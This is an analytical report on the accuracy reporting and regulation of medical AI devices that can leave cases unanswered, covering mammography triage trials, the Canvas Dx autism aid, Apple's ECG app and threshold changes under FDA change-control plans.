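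Transpara cleared 19,917 exams (63.6%), which cut the number of readings from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 under standard reading. It also recalled about 220 more women for further tests (5.5% compared with 4.8%). Roughly 13% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis under either strategy, so the extra recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones.

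The investigators had decided in advance that neither cancer detection nor recalls should worsen by more than 5% in relative terms. Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, says recalls met this standard, while OncoDaily says they did not. OncoDaily must be right, because recalls rose by 14.8%.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers, 54 of them only with AI and 24 only with standard reading. Of those 24, 11 were in exams that Transpara had scored as low risk, so nobody read them in the AI strategy. The other 13 were in exams that radiologists read with AI support.

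| Transpara score | Exams | Cancers found by standard reading | Cancers found by AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (unread in AI strategy) | 19,917 | 11 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | 11,384 | 187 | 228 |
| All | 31,301 | 198 | 228 |

All of the improvement came from the exams that radiologists read. If they had done no better on those than under standard reading, the AI strategy would have found 187 cancers, 5.6% fewer than the standard strategy, and would have failed the trial's 5% margin. Clearing the easy cases reduced the number of cancers found by 11, while better reading of the harder ones increased it by 41.

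Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares the strategies differently. Its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) sets 11 cancers missed with Transpara against 54 missed without it. But the 11 are only the cancers that Transpara cleared, while the 54 are all the cancers that standard reading missed and the AI strategy found. Counted the same way as the 54, the AI strategy missed 24, which is still fewer. The company also reports that for 91% of the 11, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer, so they were probably subtle.

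Cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 with ordinary digital mammography, which accounts for about 28 of the 30 extra cancers. It hardly changed with tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build up layers of the breast. Nine of the 11 cancers that the system cleared were in tomosynthesis exams. A regulator looking only at the combined result would miss that tomosynthesis had most of the cleared cancers and very little of the benefit.

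The FDA's clearance and the European certificate cover Transpara only as an aid to a physician who is reading the images. ScreenPoint Medical says that neither covers using it to clear the easy cases and pass the rest to a person.

### When "normal" is only a label

PRAIM, a much larger study, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany's breast screening program (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Vara's software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and made no prediction for the remaining 42%. Radiologists still read every exam, including those tagged normal. If they judged an exam tagged highly suspicious to be unremarkable, an alert prompted them to look again.

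Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures are adjusted, which matters because the radiologists chose, exam by exam, whether to use the AI software. Some used the AI viewer for exams tagged "normal" in their worklist and their old software for the others. The researchers had not expected this and had to adjust their analysis for it. Before adjustment, the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks that support their method, but these checks would have been unnecessary in a randomized trial.

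In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose exams the software had tagged normal, and 20 of these women had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with seven across the whole group, which is a good argument for leaving exams tagged normal unread. The researchers estimated that if radiologists had not read them, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

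The 20 cancers may understate how many would be missed if no radiologist read the exams tagged normal. Radiologists in the control group, who worked without the AI viewer, found 25 cancers among 107,164 exams that the software had tagged normal. Those using the viewer found 20 among 154,891, a little over half the control group's rate. The numbers are small and the women were not randomly assigned, so the gap could be due to chance or to differences between the women. It could also mean that radiologists look less carefully at an exam labeled normal. The 11 cancers in Córdoba don't have this weakness, because the standard readers there worked without AI.

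### Does comparing workflows settle the counting problem?

When investigators compare whole workflows, a manufacturer has little to gain from declining more cases. Software that cleared no mammograms would save no work, though it would miss cancers if it cleared too many. Either the software or a person answers every case, so nobody has to decide whether a missing answer is an error. This is an advantage over the counting rules for Canvas Dx and the Apple Watch.

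Coverage is valued for the work it saves, but easy cases take less time than the rest. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on an exam tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. In the AI group, 59% of exams were tagged normal, so leaving those unread would save about 46% of the reading time. The extra recalls in Córdoba would also offset some of the savings.

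The comparison also depends on how people read the harder cases, which simulations usually assume stays the same. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2022), in *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography*, applied a clearing program to 11,592 old mammograms and kept the radiologists' original verdict on every exam it did not clear. The program cleared 41.6% of the exams and avoided 31.1% of the unnecessary callbacks, with no meaningful drop in cancers detected. But because the simulation kept the original verdicts on the remaining exams, clearing exams could only reduce callbacks. The PRAIM estimate for unread exams has the same limitation.

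Recalls went up in Córdoba, possibly because the radiologists there had AI support. They were also reading a different mix of cases, with about 20 detected cancers per 1,000 exams instead of about seven, and may well have recalled more readily because they knew the easy cases were gone. The trial can't separate these explanations. A fairer test of clearing would give radiologists AI support under both strategies and leave exams unread under only one. If supported readers had also found the 11 cleared cancers, they would have found 239 in all, and clearing would have missed 4.6% of them. A screening program that is able to read every exam with AI support should give more weight to that comparison than to the published one.

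A regulator who accepts a workflow trial is therefore approving software based partly on how well its users perform. The Córdoba result comes from a single screening unit. The FDA dealt with part of this problem in 1998 by writing the second manual review into AutoPap's intended use, and a regulator could likewise write AI support or double reading into the intended use of software for mammograms.

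Some harm takes years to appear. Interval cancers are those that show up between screening rounds, and a drop in their number is better evidence of benefit than a rise in the number of cancers detected. AITIC could not compare interval cancer rates between its two strategies because every woman went through both. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women and found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). But in that trial the AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read an exam, so the result does not show that leaving exams unread is safe.

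Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring before any program adopts their approach. Rereading a sample of cleared exams would be a slow way to monitor the software. Standard readers found one cancer in about every 1,800 exams that Transpara cleared. If a clinic reread a random 5% of its cleared exams, it would expect to find one missed cancer for about every 36,000 exams the software cleared, or about one every three years at the trial's pace.

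## What the public documents reveal and leave out

The FDA can ask a company for the result of every case. Hospitals, doctors and patients usually have only the published documents, typically a press release, a summary of the evidence and the product's label. These can make a system look much better than it is, even if every number in them is true.

### Flattering figures that are true

The easiest way to make such a system look more accurate is to leave the cases it didn't answer out of the denominator. The hypothetical screening program that found 144 of 200 sick people, and gave no answer for 40 of them, has a sensitivity of 90% if those 40 are excluded and 72% if they are counted. Both figures are correct, so an advertisement can report only the higher one without stating anything false.

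A developer can also remove cases before they reach the main model. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, describes two hypothetical phone apps that detect a skin disease. Both use the same diagnostic model, but app A has a stricter quality check and rejects more photographs than app B. App A will probably look more accurate, because some of the photographs it rejects are good pictures of difficult cases.

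To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose 200 people have the disease, of whom 140 are easy cases and 60 are hard ones. The model finds 133 of the easy cases (95%) and would find 36 of the hard ones (60%) if none were rejected. The quality checks reject only hard cases.

| App | Hard cases rejected | Sensitivity on answered cases | Sensitivity, rejected cases counted as missed |
|---|---|---|---|
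| A (strict check) | 50 | 92.7% (139/150) | 69.5% (139/200) |
| B (lenient check) | 10 | 85.8% (163/190) | 81.5% (163/200) |

App A has the better headline figure but finds 24 fewer sick people. If its maker also drops the rejected photographs from the study's records, nobody outside the company can tell.

Moving the cut-off after seeing the results is another method. Canvas Dx gave 57 negative results in its main study, one of them wrong. Suppose Cognoa had been free to adjust the lower threshold afterward. Unless the child with the wrong result had the lowest score of the 57, the company could have tightened the threshold until that result became "No Result", and then reported a negative predictive value of 100% instead of 98.2%. The figure would be true of the children in the study but a poor forecast for the next clinic, because the company would have fitted the threshold to one child's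 score. (The published account is consistent with Cognoa having set its cut-offs beforehand.)

In the draft, the FDA recommends that companies finalize the study protocol and analysis plan before they begin, and that they keep the test data hidden from the model's developers. It also wants to know which version of the software the company tested, so it can check whether anyone adjusted the model based on the results.

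None of these precautions applies to public announcements. A company can run a careful study, report every unanswered case to the regulator, and still leave out the words "among patients who received a result" when it announces the findings. The regulator can also omit those words from its own announcement.

### The Canvas Dx press release

The FDA's press release announcing the authorization of Canvas Dx, then called the Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid, used two different denominators. It disclosed that the software gave a positive or negative result for 32% of the 425 children. It also gave two predictive values, 81% and 98%, and stated that they apply to children who got one of those results.

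In one sentence, the FDA credits the device with "an accurate ASD determination" for 98.4% of the patients who had autism and 78.9% of those who did not, without saying that these figures are the sensitivity and specificity for answered cases only. Applied to all patients, the percentages would mean that the software correctly classified about 120 of the 122 autistic children and 239 of the 303 others. It actually classified 63 and 56 of them correctly.

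In the paragraph on risks, the FDA changes the denominators to include every child who got no answer. It reports false positives as 15 out of 303 children without autism, and false negatives as one out of 122 children with it.

| Group and denominator | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not autistic, answered cases (71) | 78.9% | 21.1% | Excluded |
| Not autistic, all cases (303) | 18.5% | 5.0% | 76.6% |
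| **Not autistic, press release** | **78.9%** | **5.0%** | **Not given** |
| Autistic, answered cases (64) | 98.4% | 1.6% | Excluded |
| Autistic, all cases (122) | 51.6% | 0.8% | 47.5% |
| **Autistic, press release** | **98.4%** | **0.8%** | **Not given** |

For both groups, the FDA ended up with the more flattering of the two available figures for right answers and for wrong ones. Readers can detect this kind of mixing by adding up the percentages. Among children without autism, 78.9% right and 5.0% wrong leaves 16% unaccounted for. That remainder would be zero if the figures covered only the children who got an answer, and more than 75% if they covered all of them.

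Either denominator would have been reasonable on its own. Fifteen out of 303 is the right figure for a parent deciding whether to try the software, since it is the chance that a child without autism will get a false positive. The 21% describes how the software performs when it gives a result. Nothing suggests that the FDA meant to mislead anyone, since it printed both the fractions and the coverage.

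A reader could reconstruct most of the results from the press release, though few parents or pediatricians will. The software gave answers for 32% of 425 children, or about 136. If 15 false positives made up 19% of the positive results, there were about 79 positives, 64 of them correct. That leaves 57 negatives, 56 of them correct. The software therefore identified about 64 of the 122 autistic children, or 52%, which is within a percentage point of the true figure.

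The FDA's explanation of "No Result" also makes the software look better than the facts do. All 425 children had complete inputs, and the 290 without a result had scores between two thresholds that Cognoa had chosen. But in its release, the FDA says the software reports no result when there is "insufficient information" for its algorithm to make a diagnosis, which sounds as if a parent had skipped some questions.

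### Apple's "99 percent"

A condition attached to an accuracy figure can easily get lost, even when the first reporter includes it. Scientific American's *Here's the Data behind Apple's New Heart-Monitoring App*, a 2018 story republished from the health news site STAT, first says that the Apple Watch's ECG app detects atrial fibrillation 99% of the time "when" it can get a reading, then adds that the app could not read about 10% of the recordings in the study. This is good practice, and better than the FDA's wording for Canvas Dx, but anyone who shortens it to "99% accurate" leaves out the recordings the app could not read.

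The two numbers are slightly wrong. The app's sensitivity on the cases it answered was 98.3%, and the 99% is probably the share of its answers that were correct (474 of 479). The app gave no answer for 12.2% of recordings. Its sensitivity including those recordings was 85.2%, which no headline reported.

Sekar Kathiresan of Massachusetts General Hospital told STAT that consumers should care most about the chance that a positive result is right, which he put at about 45% for people using the app. Given the study's sensitivity and specificity, that would imply that about one user in 290 has atrial fibrillation. If 2% of users had it, the chance would be 83%. In the study, where about half the participants had the condition, at least 236 of the 241 positive results were right. A company that counts every unanswered case can therefore still mislead customers through its choice of study population.

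### What the binding rules require

Companies have some freedom in their publicity, but the special controls for each device type specify what they must test and what the label must contain. The FDA wrote these three sets of controls when it authorized the first products, and published them all in 2022. The sets differ in how they handle unanswered cases.

The consumer ECG rule is in FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022). The autism rule appeared in the Federal Register (2022). The retinal software rule is in *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* of the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

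| Device type | Accuracy measures required | Requirement closest to coverage | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer ECG software | Sensitivity, and either specificity or positive predictive value | Show the ability to obtain a recording good enough "for display and analysis" | None |
| Retinal software | Sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values | Evaluate these "across the range of available device outcomes" | None |
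| Autism diagnosis aid | Sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values | Describe each output and its clinical interpretation in the labeling | None |

Only the ECG rule requires a company to show that its product can get a usable input. The rule sets no minimum share of usable recordings, so a regulator would have to decide whether 91%, the readable share in Apple's study, is enough, or whether 60% would be. The requirement also covers only the quality of the recording, not whether the algorithm can classify it. Nineteen of Apple's recordings were readable but did not fit the algorithm's categories, and seven of those came from people with atrial fibrillation. A later product could decline to classify many more readable recordings and still meet the requirement.

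The retinal rule is harder to interpret. IDx-DR can output "insufficient quality", so "the range of available device outcomes" might include that result. The labeling must also summarize the device's clinical performance "for each output, with confidence intervals". But sensitivity cannot be calculated for an "insufficient quality" output, and a company could argue that the rule's wording refers only to disease results. The makers of the retinal products discussed earlier all reported imageability or diagnosability, so reviewers may have adopted the broader reading. The rule also requires companies to provide training in taking good pictures and to measure how much results vary with the user and the camera, which should help coverage indirectly.

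Of the three rules, the autism rule has the least about coverage, although the first product under it had by far the lowest coverage. A company could comply by publishing four performance figures for answered cases and explaining "No Result" in words. The rule names only the usual four measures, though its requirement that the label include "any performance measures" might also cover a measured answer rate. Unlike the other two, it usefully requires the label to describe how the company determined its cut-offs, so a doctor should be able to learn that a developer chose them to reach particular predictive values.

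The difference probably comes from the risks the FDA identified for each type of device, because the agency sets special controls to reduce those risks. For consumer ECG software, the FDA listed a poor signal that leads to a missed arrhythmia. For autism aids, its list in the Federal Register includes false positives, false negatives and misinterpretation of results, but not the risk that a child gets no result. The omission is odd, because the FDA had said in its press release that getting no result could lead to misdiagnosis or a delayed diagnosis.

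### How much the summaries disclose

The detailed summaries for Apple's app and Canvas Dx came from De Novo decisions, which are rare. Of the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list by July 2023, 20 came through De Novo and three through premarket approval. The other 668 used the 510(k) route, where the company supplies the public summary.

Those summaries often omit facts much more basic than coverage. Of the summaries for the 691 devices, 323 (47%) gave no study design. Only 166 (24%) reported sensitivity and 152 (22%) specificity, while 43 gave a positive predictive value and 36 a negative one. Only 42 listed any potential risks to health. Some gaps are harmless, since the list includes body scanners and measuring software for which sensitivity may have no meaning. But buyers can ask which patients a sensitivity figure excludes only for the minority of devices whose summaries report one.

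De Novo summaries seem to be more complete, though there are few of them. Nine of the 20 (45%) had no safety assessment, compared with 486 of the 668 summaries (73%) from the 510(k) route.

*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared companies' advertising with their 510(k) summaries for 119 devices with substantial software that the FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. It classified 15 devices as "discrepant" because their marketing described AI that neither the summary nor the FDA's list of AI devices mentioned. It classified eight as "contentious" because their marketing only hinted at AI, with words such as "smart". The other 96 were consistent.

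This comparison covers only whether companies claimed to use AI, so it cannot show how often advertisements quote accuracy on answered cases alone. The abstract gives the share of consistent devices as 84%, but that figure counts each contentious device as half consistent. Without those half counts, the share is 96 of 119, or 81%. The researchers also could not retrieve a summary for about 2,400 of the 3,500 records they started with, so the result covers only devices whose summaries they could find.

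A registered trial lets outsiders check whether a company chose its main measures in advance. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues at MIT searched for such trials for 1,357 AI devices authorized through December 5, 2025. They found registered prospective trials for 34 (2.5%), posted results for 12, and tests of patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for three. Cajas Ordóñez advises hospitals to ask a vendor for the trial's registration number and primary endpoint, whether the patients resemble their own, and who was excluded. If the system can decline cases, hospitals should also ask how many of the trial's patients got no answer and how many of those were sick.

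No audit published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how many FDA summaries report failed or uncertain outputs. The six summaries discussed so far, for Apple's app, Canvas Dx and four retinal products, all give some measure of coverage, and at least five let a reader work out how many of the people who got no answer had the condition. These six are a poor guide to the rest because they cover well-known products whose no-answer output is hard to overlook. A proper audit would need to identify every device that can decline a case, then check whether its summary gives the number of unanswered cases and their true condition.

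### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's clearest advice on the problem so far is in an appendix to the 2025 draft. The agency warns that quality checks may discard cases that are "truly hard", which can distort sensitivity and specificity and leave more patients than necessary without a result. It therefore recommends that companies analyze the rejected cases, check what proportion the software rejected, and recalculate performance as if the model had got all of them wrong.

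That last calculation is the intention-to-diagnose count, which readers had to work out themselves under the 2007 guidance. The draft calls for it directly but sets no pass mark.

However, the advice covers only quality checks. It appears under the heading of AI-based steps that come before the main model, whereas Canvas Dx returns "No Result" after the model has run, when the score falls between the cut-offs. The same reasoning surely applies to those cases, since they are even more likely to be the hard ones. But a company could argue that the recommendation does not apply because its software passed every input to the model. Elsewhere in the appendix, the FDA says that companies should validate all of a device's outputs, and it suggests likelihood ratios for software that sorts patients into several risk groups. A company could treat "No Result" as one of those groups and produce the kind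 of table that the FDA statistician Biswas proposed in 2019.

A worst-case analysis also might not be made public. The FDA wants companies to send it a full accounting of everyone enrolled, but its list of what belongs in the public summary doesn't include the answer rate. It does include the type of model, the development and test data, the statistical confidence of predictions, and any plans for updates. The agency also offers a format for a "model card", a short standardized description of an AI product, with entries for accuracy and for "known biases or failure modes". A company might mention unanswered cases under either one.

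The FDA's own example of a public summary shows how such a document can leave out the cases a device declines to answer. The fictional product reads electrocardiograms to screen for "Disease X" and has three outputs: disease present, disease unlikely, and an error message if the recording fails the quality checks. The results table has rows for positive and negative only. These add up to all 25,000 patients in the study, so either every recording passed or the failures were removed before the results were counted. The example lists reasons for excluding patients, such as missing technical data or a recording of the wrong length, but not how many patients the study excluded.

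The missing row could affect whether the product passes. In the example, sensitivity is 84% (4,200 of 5,000), and the lower confidence limit must be at least 75%. If another 600 people with the disease had received the error message, including them would lower sensitivity to exactly 75%, and the lower limit would miss the goal. Those 600 would be just under 11% of the people with the disease, about the same failure rate as in Apple's study.

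A plain-language explanation of the results has the same weakness. It states that in a group of 1,000 patients, the software will correctly identify about 168 of the 200 who have the disease. That assumes every patient gets an answer. If a tenth of the sick patients got the error message instead, the software would correctly identify about 151.

Companies do not yet have to take any of this into account. The FDA issued the draft on January 7, 2025, and its web page still marked the draft "Not for implementation" in July 2026. The FDA had earlier put finalizing the draft on its B-list, for documents it would publish if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on October 1, 2026 the agency moved it to the top priorities for the next 12 months, along with a new draft on generative AI. Even the final version will be a recommendation,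 so the special controls will remain the only binding text specific to each device type, unless the FDA amends them.

The example can still be fixed by adding one row for the error message, split by true condition. Companies are likely to copy the format.

### What Europe requires companies to publish

European buyers may have less public information. Article 32 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices. ChestLink, the software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, is in class IIb, so it does not need a summary. A required summary must cover the clinical evaluation, the remaining risks and any alternatives to the device, but the article does not list the share of cases the device leaves unanswered.

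For the lower device classes, the instructions for use must state the device's "performance characteristics", and a manufacturer with a website must post this information there. The regulation does not specify which characteristics to report for diagnostic software or which patients to count. A company could publish its software's sensitivity on the cases it answered without stating what share of cases that was, and a hospital would have to ask for that figure.

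## Changing the cut-off after authorization

A developer can alter a system's coverage and accuracy in seconds by moving its cut-off, without changing the model. If the cut-off moves far enough, the study results the regulator reviewed no longer describe the product on sale.

*Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools* (Ko, Kline and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers took an existing model that estimates the probability of autism from six features of a child's behavior, which human raters had scored from videos of 1,031 children. With one cut-off at 0.5, the model answered for every child. The researchers then tried millions of pairs of cut-offs, with the model declining to answer when a child's score fell between the two.

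| Most cases the model may decline | Aim | Sensitivity, answered cases | Specificity, answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One cut-off at 0.5 | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| 30% | Best balance | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| 50% | Best balance | 86.4% | 74.9% |
| 50% | High sensitivity | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| 50% | High specificity | 66.7% | 89.6% |

The last two rows come from the same model with the same limit on declining, but a clinic would experience them as different products. The gains also mean that fewer children get an answer. At the best-balanced setting with a 50% limit, the model was right on 82% of the cases it answered. If it declined the full 50%, it would classify about 41% of all the children correctly, compared with 69% when it answered every case.

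These figures are probably too good, because the researchers chose and tested the cut-offs on the same children, as they acknowledge. They also write that reaching 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would require declining roughly 20–30% of cases, but their results imply more than 40%. With a 40% limit, the best sensitivity and specificity add up to 156 points, and 80% on both would require 160.

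### The 2025 Canvas Dx clearance

On April 11, 2025, the FDA cleared a 510(k) submission from Cognoa, the maker of Canvas Dx, that asked only for permission to make future changes. The software was identical to the version the agency had authorized in 2021, except that "No Result" had been renamed "Indeterminate", and Cognoa did no new clinical testing.

The permission is a predetermined change control plan, which allows three kinds of change. Cognoa may adjust the cut-offs based on new data, retrain the model on the same inputs, or add inputs that parents, video analysts or doctors can report through the existing questionnaires. Cognoa writes in the public summary that adjusting the cut-offs can produce more answers while maintaining or improving both predictive values.

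A manufacturer must normally file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes an exception for changes consistent with a plan that the FDA reviewed along with the device. If the manufacturer departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must file a new submission, and failing to do so violates federal law.

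*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2024) gives the FDA's nonbinding advice on these plans. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August 2025 version, which also covers labeling and quality-system duties. Plans are optional and still fairly rare. Of the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had authorized by the end of 2024, Carvalho (2025) counts 15 with a plan. EarliPoint, another autism aid of the same regulatory type, has no plan, according to the FDA's record of its March 2026 clearance.

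Under a plan, the FDA approves a procedure for changing and testing the device, and the company carries it out itself. Patients benefit if a better cut-off reaches them without months of review. But outsiders can't check whether Cognoa is following the procedure, because the public summary omits the details. It gives no minimum coverage or predictive values, and it does not define "maintaining". Going by the summary alone, Cognoa could tighten the cut-offs to raise the predictive values, which would leave more children without an answer, though the unpublished protocol may well limit this.

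The summary also misprints the confidence interval for the one figure that would serve as a baseline for coverage, the share of children who got an answer. It gives that share as 31.76%, with an interval of 63.58% to 87.67%, which does not contain the estimate. The upper end is the same as the one printed for specificity, so someone probably copied it from there. The original study had 135 answers for 425 children, which implies an interval of about 27.4% to 36.4%.

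### Coverage since the original study

Cognoa had already revised the cut-offs in 2023, and its researchers also described that revision as part of a predetermined change control plan. The 2025 summary does not mention the 2023 revision and reports only the results of the original study. Published results from clinics show higher coverage than that study.

In *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device into the ECHO Autism*, Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025) followed 80 children in primary care. All 42 of the software's answers matched the final diagnosis, but the doctors had seen the software's result before making that diagnosis. Cognoa has also analyzed the first 254 prescriptions in ordinary practice. The table also includes the 28 children from the Washington specialist clinic whom Resnik and colleagues studied in 2025.

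| Group | Children | Autistic | All children answered | Autistic children answered | Other children answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 425 | 29% | 32% | 52% (64/122) | 23% (71/303) |
| Primary care, 2022–2023 | 80 | 60% | 53% | 83% (40/48) | 6% (2/32) |
| First 254 prescriptions | 254 | 55% | 63% | 80% (111/139) | 43% (49/115) |
| Specialist clinic, 2025 | 28 | 68% | 79% | 89% (17/19) | 56% (5/9) |

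In the primary care study, the software's overall coverage was 53%. It gave 40 positive results for autism and only two negative ones, so it almost never ruled autism out. Coverage was about 20 points higher than in the original study, apparently without any change in the cut-offs, since Sohl and colleagues report that Cognoa updated them after the primary care study ended. The new cut-offs may therefore not explain the whole rise to 63%.

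Part of that rise comes from the mix of patients. The software answers more often for autistic children, who made up almost twice as large a share of the 254 prescriptions as of the original study. If the software answered and erred at the same rates in a group with the original study's mix, it would answer for about 53% of the children.

The same adjustment removes the apparent gain in positive predictive value, which rose from 80.8% in the original study to 92.4% in ordinary practice but would be about 80% with the original mix. The negative predictive value would be about 99%. This is still a good result for Cognoa because it suggests many more answers at roughly the same predictive values, which is the plan's stated aim. The comparison is imperfect because the specialists who supplied the reference diagnoses for the 254 children reviewed the same questionnaires and videos the software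 had used, so they may have agreed with it more often than specialists who examined the children would have.

Resnik and colleagues suggest that the patients, the referrals or the setting might explain the high coverage at the specialist clinic. They do not say which cut-offs the software used. A hospital would need to know the cut-offs to compare its own coverage with theirs.

### The cases a looser cut-off adds

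Cognoa also calculated what the software's results for the 254 children would have been under other cut-offs. Moving the two cut-offs closer together doesn't change the existing answers, so subtracting the original results from the new ones shows how the software would have done on the additional children it answered.

| Cut-offs | Answers | Right | Wrong | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
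|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 55 | 55 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| In use | 160 | 150 | 10 | 92.4% (110/119) | 97.6% (40/41) |
| Loose | 205 | 179 | 26 | 84.5% (120/142) | 93.7% (59/63) |
| **Newly answered under the loose cut-offs** | **45** | **29** | **16** | **43% (10/23)** | **86% (19/22)** |

The loose version would easily have met the original goals of 65% and 85%, because the many reliable answers from the easier cases would have kept the average up. But more than half of its additional positive results would have been wrong, and a regulator who checks only the overall predictive values would miss this.

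Loosening the cut-offs might still be worthwhile, since 29 more children would get a correct answer. That depends on how much harm the 13 extra false positives and three extra false negatives would do. A doctor who knew that a positive result came from the newly answered range could treat it with more caution, but the result would normally just read "positive".

The calculation also shows why a plan needs to define "maintaining" accuracy. Cognoa's researchers looked for statistically significant declines. Under the loose cut-offs, they found one in positive predictive value, but the fall in specificity on answered cases, from 81.6% to 72.8%, was not statistically significant, even though they considered it clinically significant. This test is also easier to pass with less data, because differences in small samples are rarely statistically significant. A safer rule would require the company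 to show that any decline is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

Another option is to leave the cut-offs alone and tell doctors more about the unanswered cases. Canvas Dx now grades each indeterminate result as low, moderate or high. Resnik and colleagues report that in the data Cognoa used to develop these grades, 5% of the children graded low were autistic, compared with 25% of those graded moderate and 35% of those graded high. Coverage does not change, but a doctor can use the grade to decide which child to refer first.

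### Apple's wider heart-rate range

Apple used the ordinary regulatory route to change which recordings its ECG app would classify. In 2020, ECG 2.0 raised the upper heart-rate limit for identifying atrial fibrillation from 120 to 150 beats per minute and added a separate result for a fast heartbeat without atrial fibrillation. These changes widened the app's scope, whereas Cognoa's plan lets the company change how confident its software must be before it answers.

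Apple submitted a new 510(k) for the update, which was meant to classify more recordings, and included a new trial of about 546 people. The summary hosted by Innolitics lists a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 99.3% "in classifiable recordings", close to the first version's 98.3% and 99.6%. Unlike the first version's summary, it omits the number of recordings the app failed to classify, so readers can't tell how much coverage improved.

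The summary also doesn't give separate results for heart rates between 120 and 150, the range in which the app had newly begun to identify atrial fibrillation. It breaks accuracy down only by age, sex and race. The trial enrolled 305 people with atrial fibrillation, so a sensitivity of 98.5% means that the app misclassified at most five of them. If all five had been among 25 people with a fast heart rate, sensitivity in that group would have been only 80%, with no change in the overall figure. Apple gathered new clinical evidence before releasing its change, whereas Cognoa's plan does not require Cognoa to submit any. But the public still can't see how Apple's app performed on the cases it added.

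### What monitoring would have to cover

Coverage is the simplest thing to monitor, because the software can count its own answers without anyone knowing the true diagnoses. It can also count positive and negative results separately, which would have revealed the shortage of negative results in the primary care study. A sudden change in coverage would not necessarily mean the software had got worse, since coverage also depends on patients and staff, as in eye screening.

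To interpret a change, the company needs to know the mix of cases. It should report coverage separately for patients with and without the condition, and adjust predictive values to a fixed prevalence. Otherwise it could report an improvement that came only from selling its product to clinics where the condition is more common.

Errors among the newly answered cases are the hardest to track. After a change of cut-off, the software can identify these cases by recording what the old setting would have returned for each patient. After retraining, the company would have to keep running the old model in the background to identify them. If positive results in the new range were right 43% of the time, as in Cognoa's calculation, the company would also need about 35 of them to have a good chance of showing that they fell short of 65%. At the rate in that calculation, collecting that many would mean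 following nearly 400 children.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including which metrics to follow and what should trigger a response. In April 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, on managing AI devices throughout their life. Neither document is binding on manufacturers.

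Cognoa must already monitor its algorithm continuously. Two specialists review each child's inputs without knowing the software's result, and a third settles disagreements. They also review the unanswered cases, so the company can calculate coverage by true condition and test new cut-offs on children for whom the current ones give no answer. But those children also have the least certain diagnoses. The treating clinician's diagnosis was available for 39 of the children with an indeterminate result, and it differed from the specialists' diagnosis for nine of them.

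## What happens to people who get no answer

An evaluator can count a patient who gets no answer as missed or as referred, but what happens to the patient depends on the instructions that come with the result and whether anyone follows them. The FDA authorized IDx-DR, Canvas Dx and Apple's ECG app through the same route, but their instructions differ a lot.

### Instructions after a no-answer output

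| Device | Output | Who reads it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | "Insufficient quality" | Clinic staff | Retest immediately or refer to an eye care provider |
| Canvas Dx | "No Result" | The child's doctor | Consider additional standardized testing |
| Apple ECG app, unclassified rhythm or heart rate | "Inconclusive" | The user | Talk to a doctor if the result repeats or you feel unwell |
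| Apple ECG app, poor recording | "Inconclusive due to a poor reading" | The user | None in the message |

IDx-DR has the firmest instructions. The FDA's summary warns that patients who get no result even after eye drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as cataract, and that an eye care provider should see them.

The wording for Canvas Dx is weaker. According to the summary on Innolitics, doctors "may" seek additional standardized testing, especially when the result is neither positive nor negative. The summary names no test and sets no deadline. Many pediatricians could not do the testing themselves. Sohl and colleagues note that the two most common autism tests both require formal training, and that one takes 2 to 2.5 hours and the other 60 to 90 minutes or longer. After a "No Result", then, most families depend on their doctor to refer them to a specialist.

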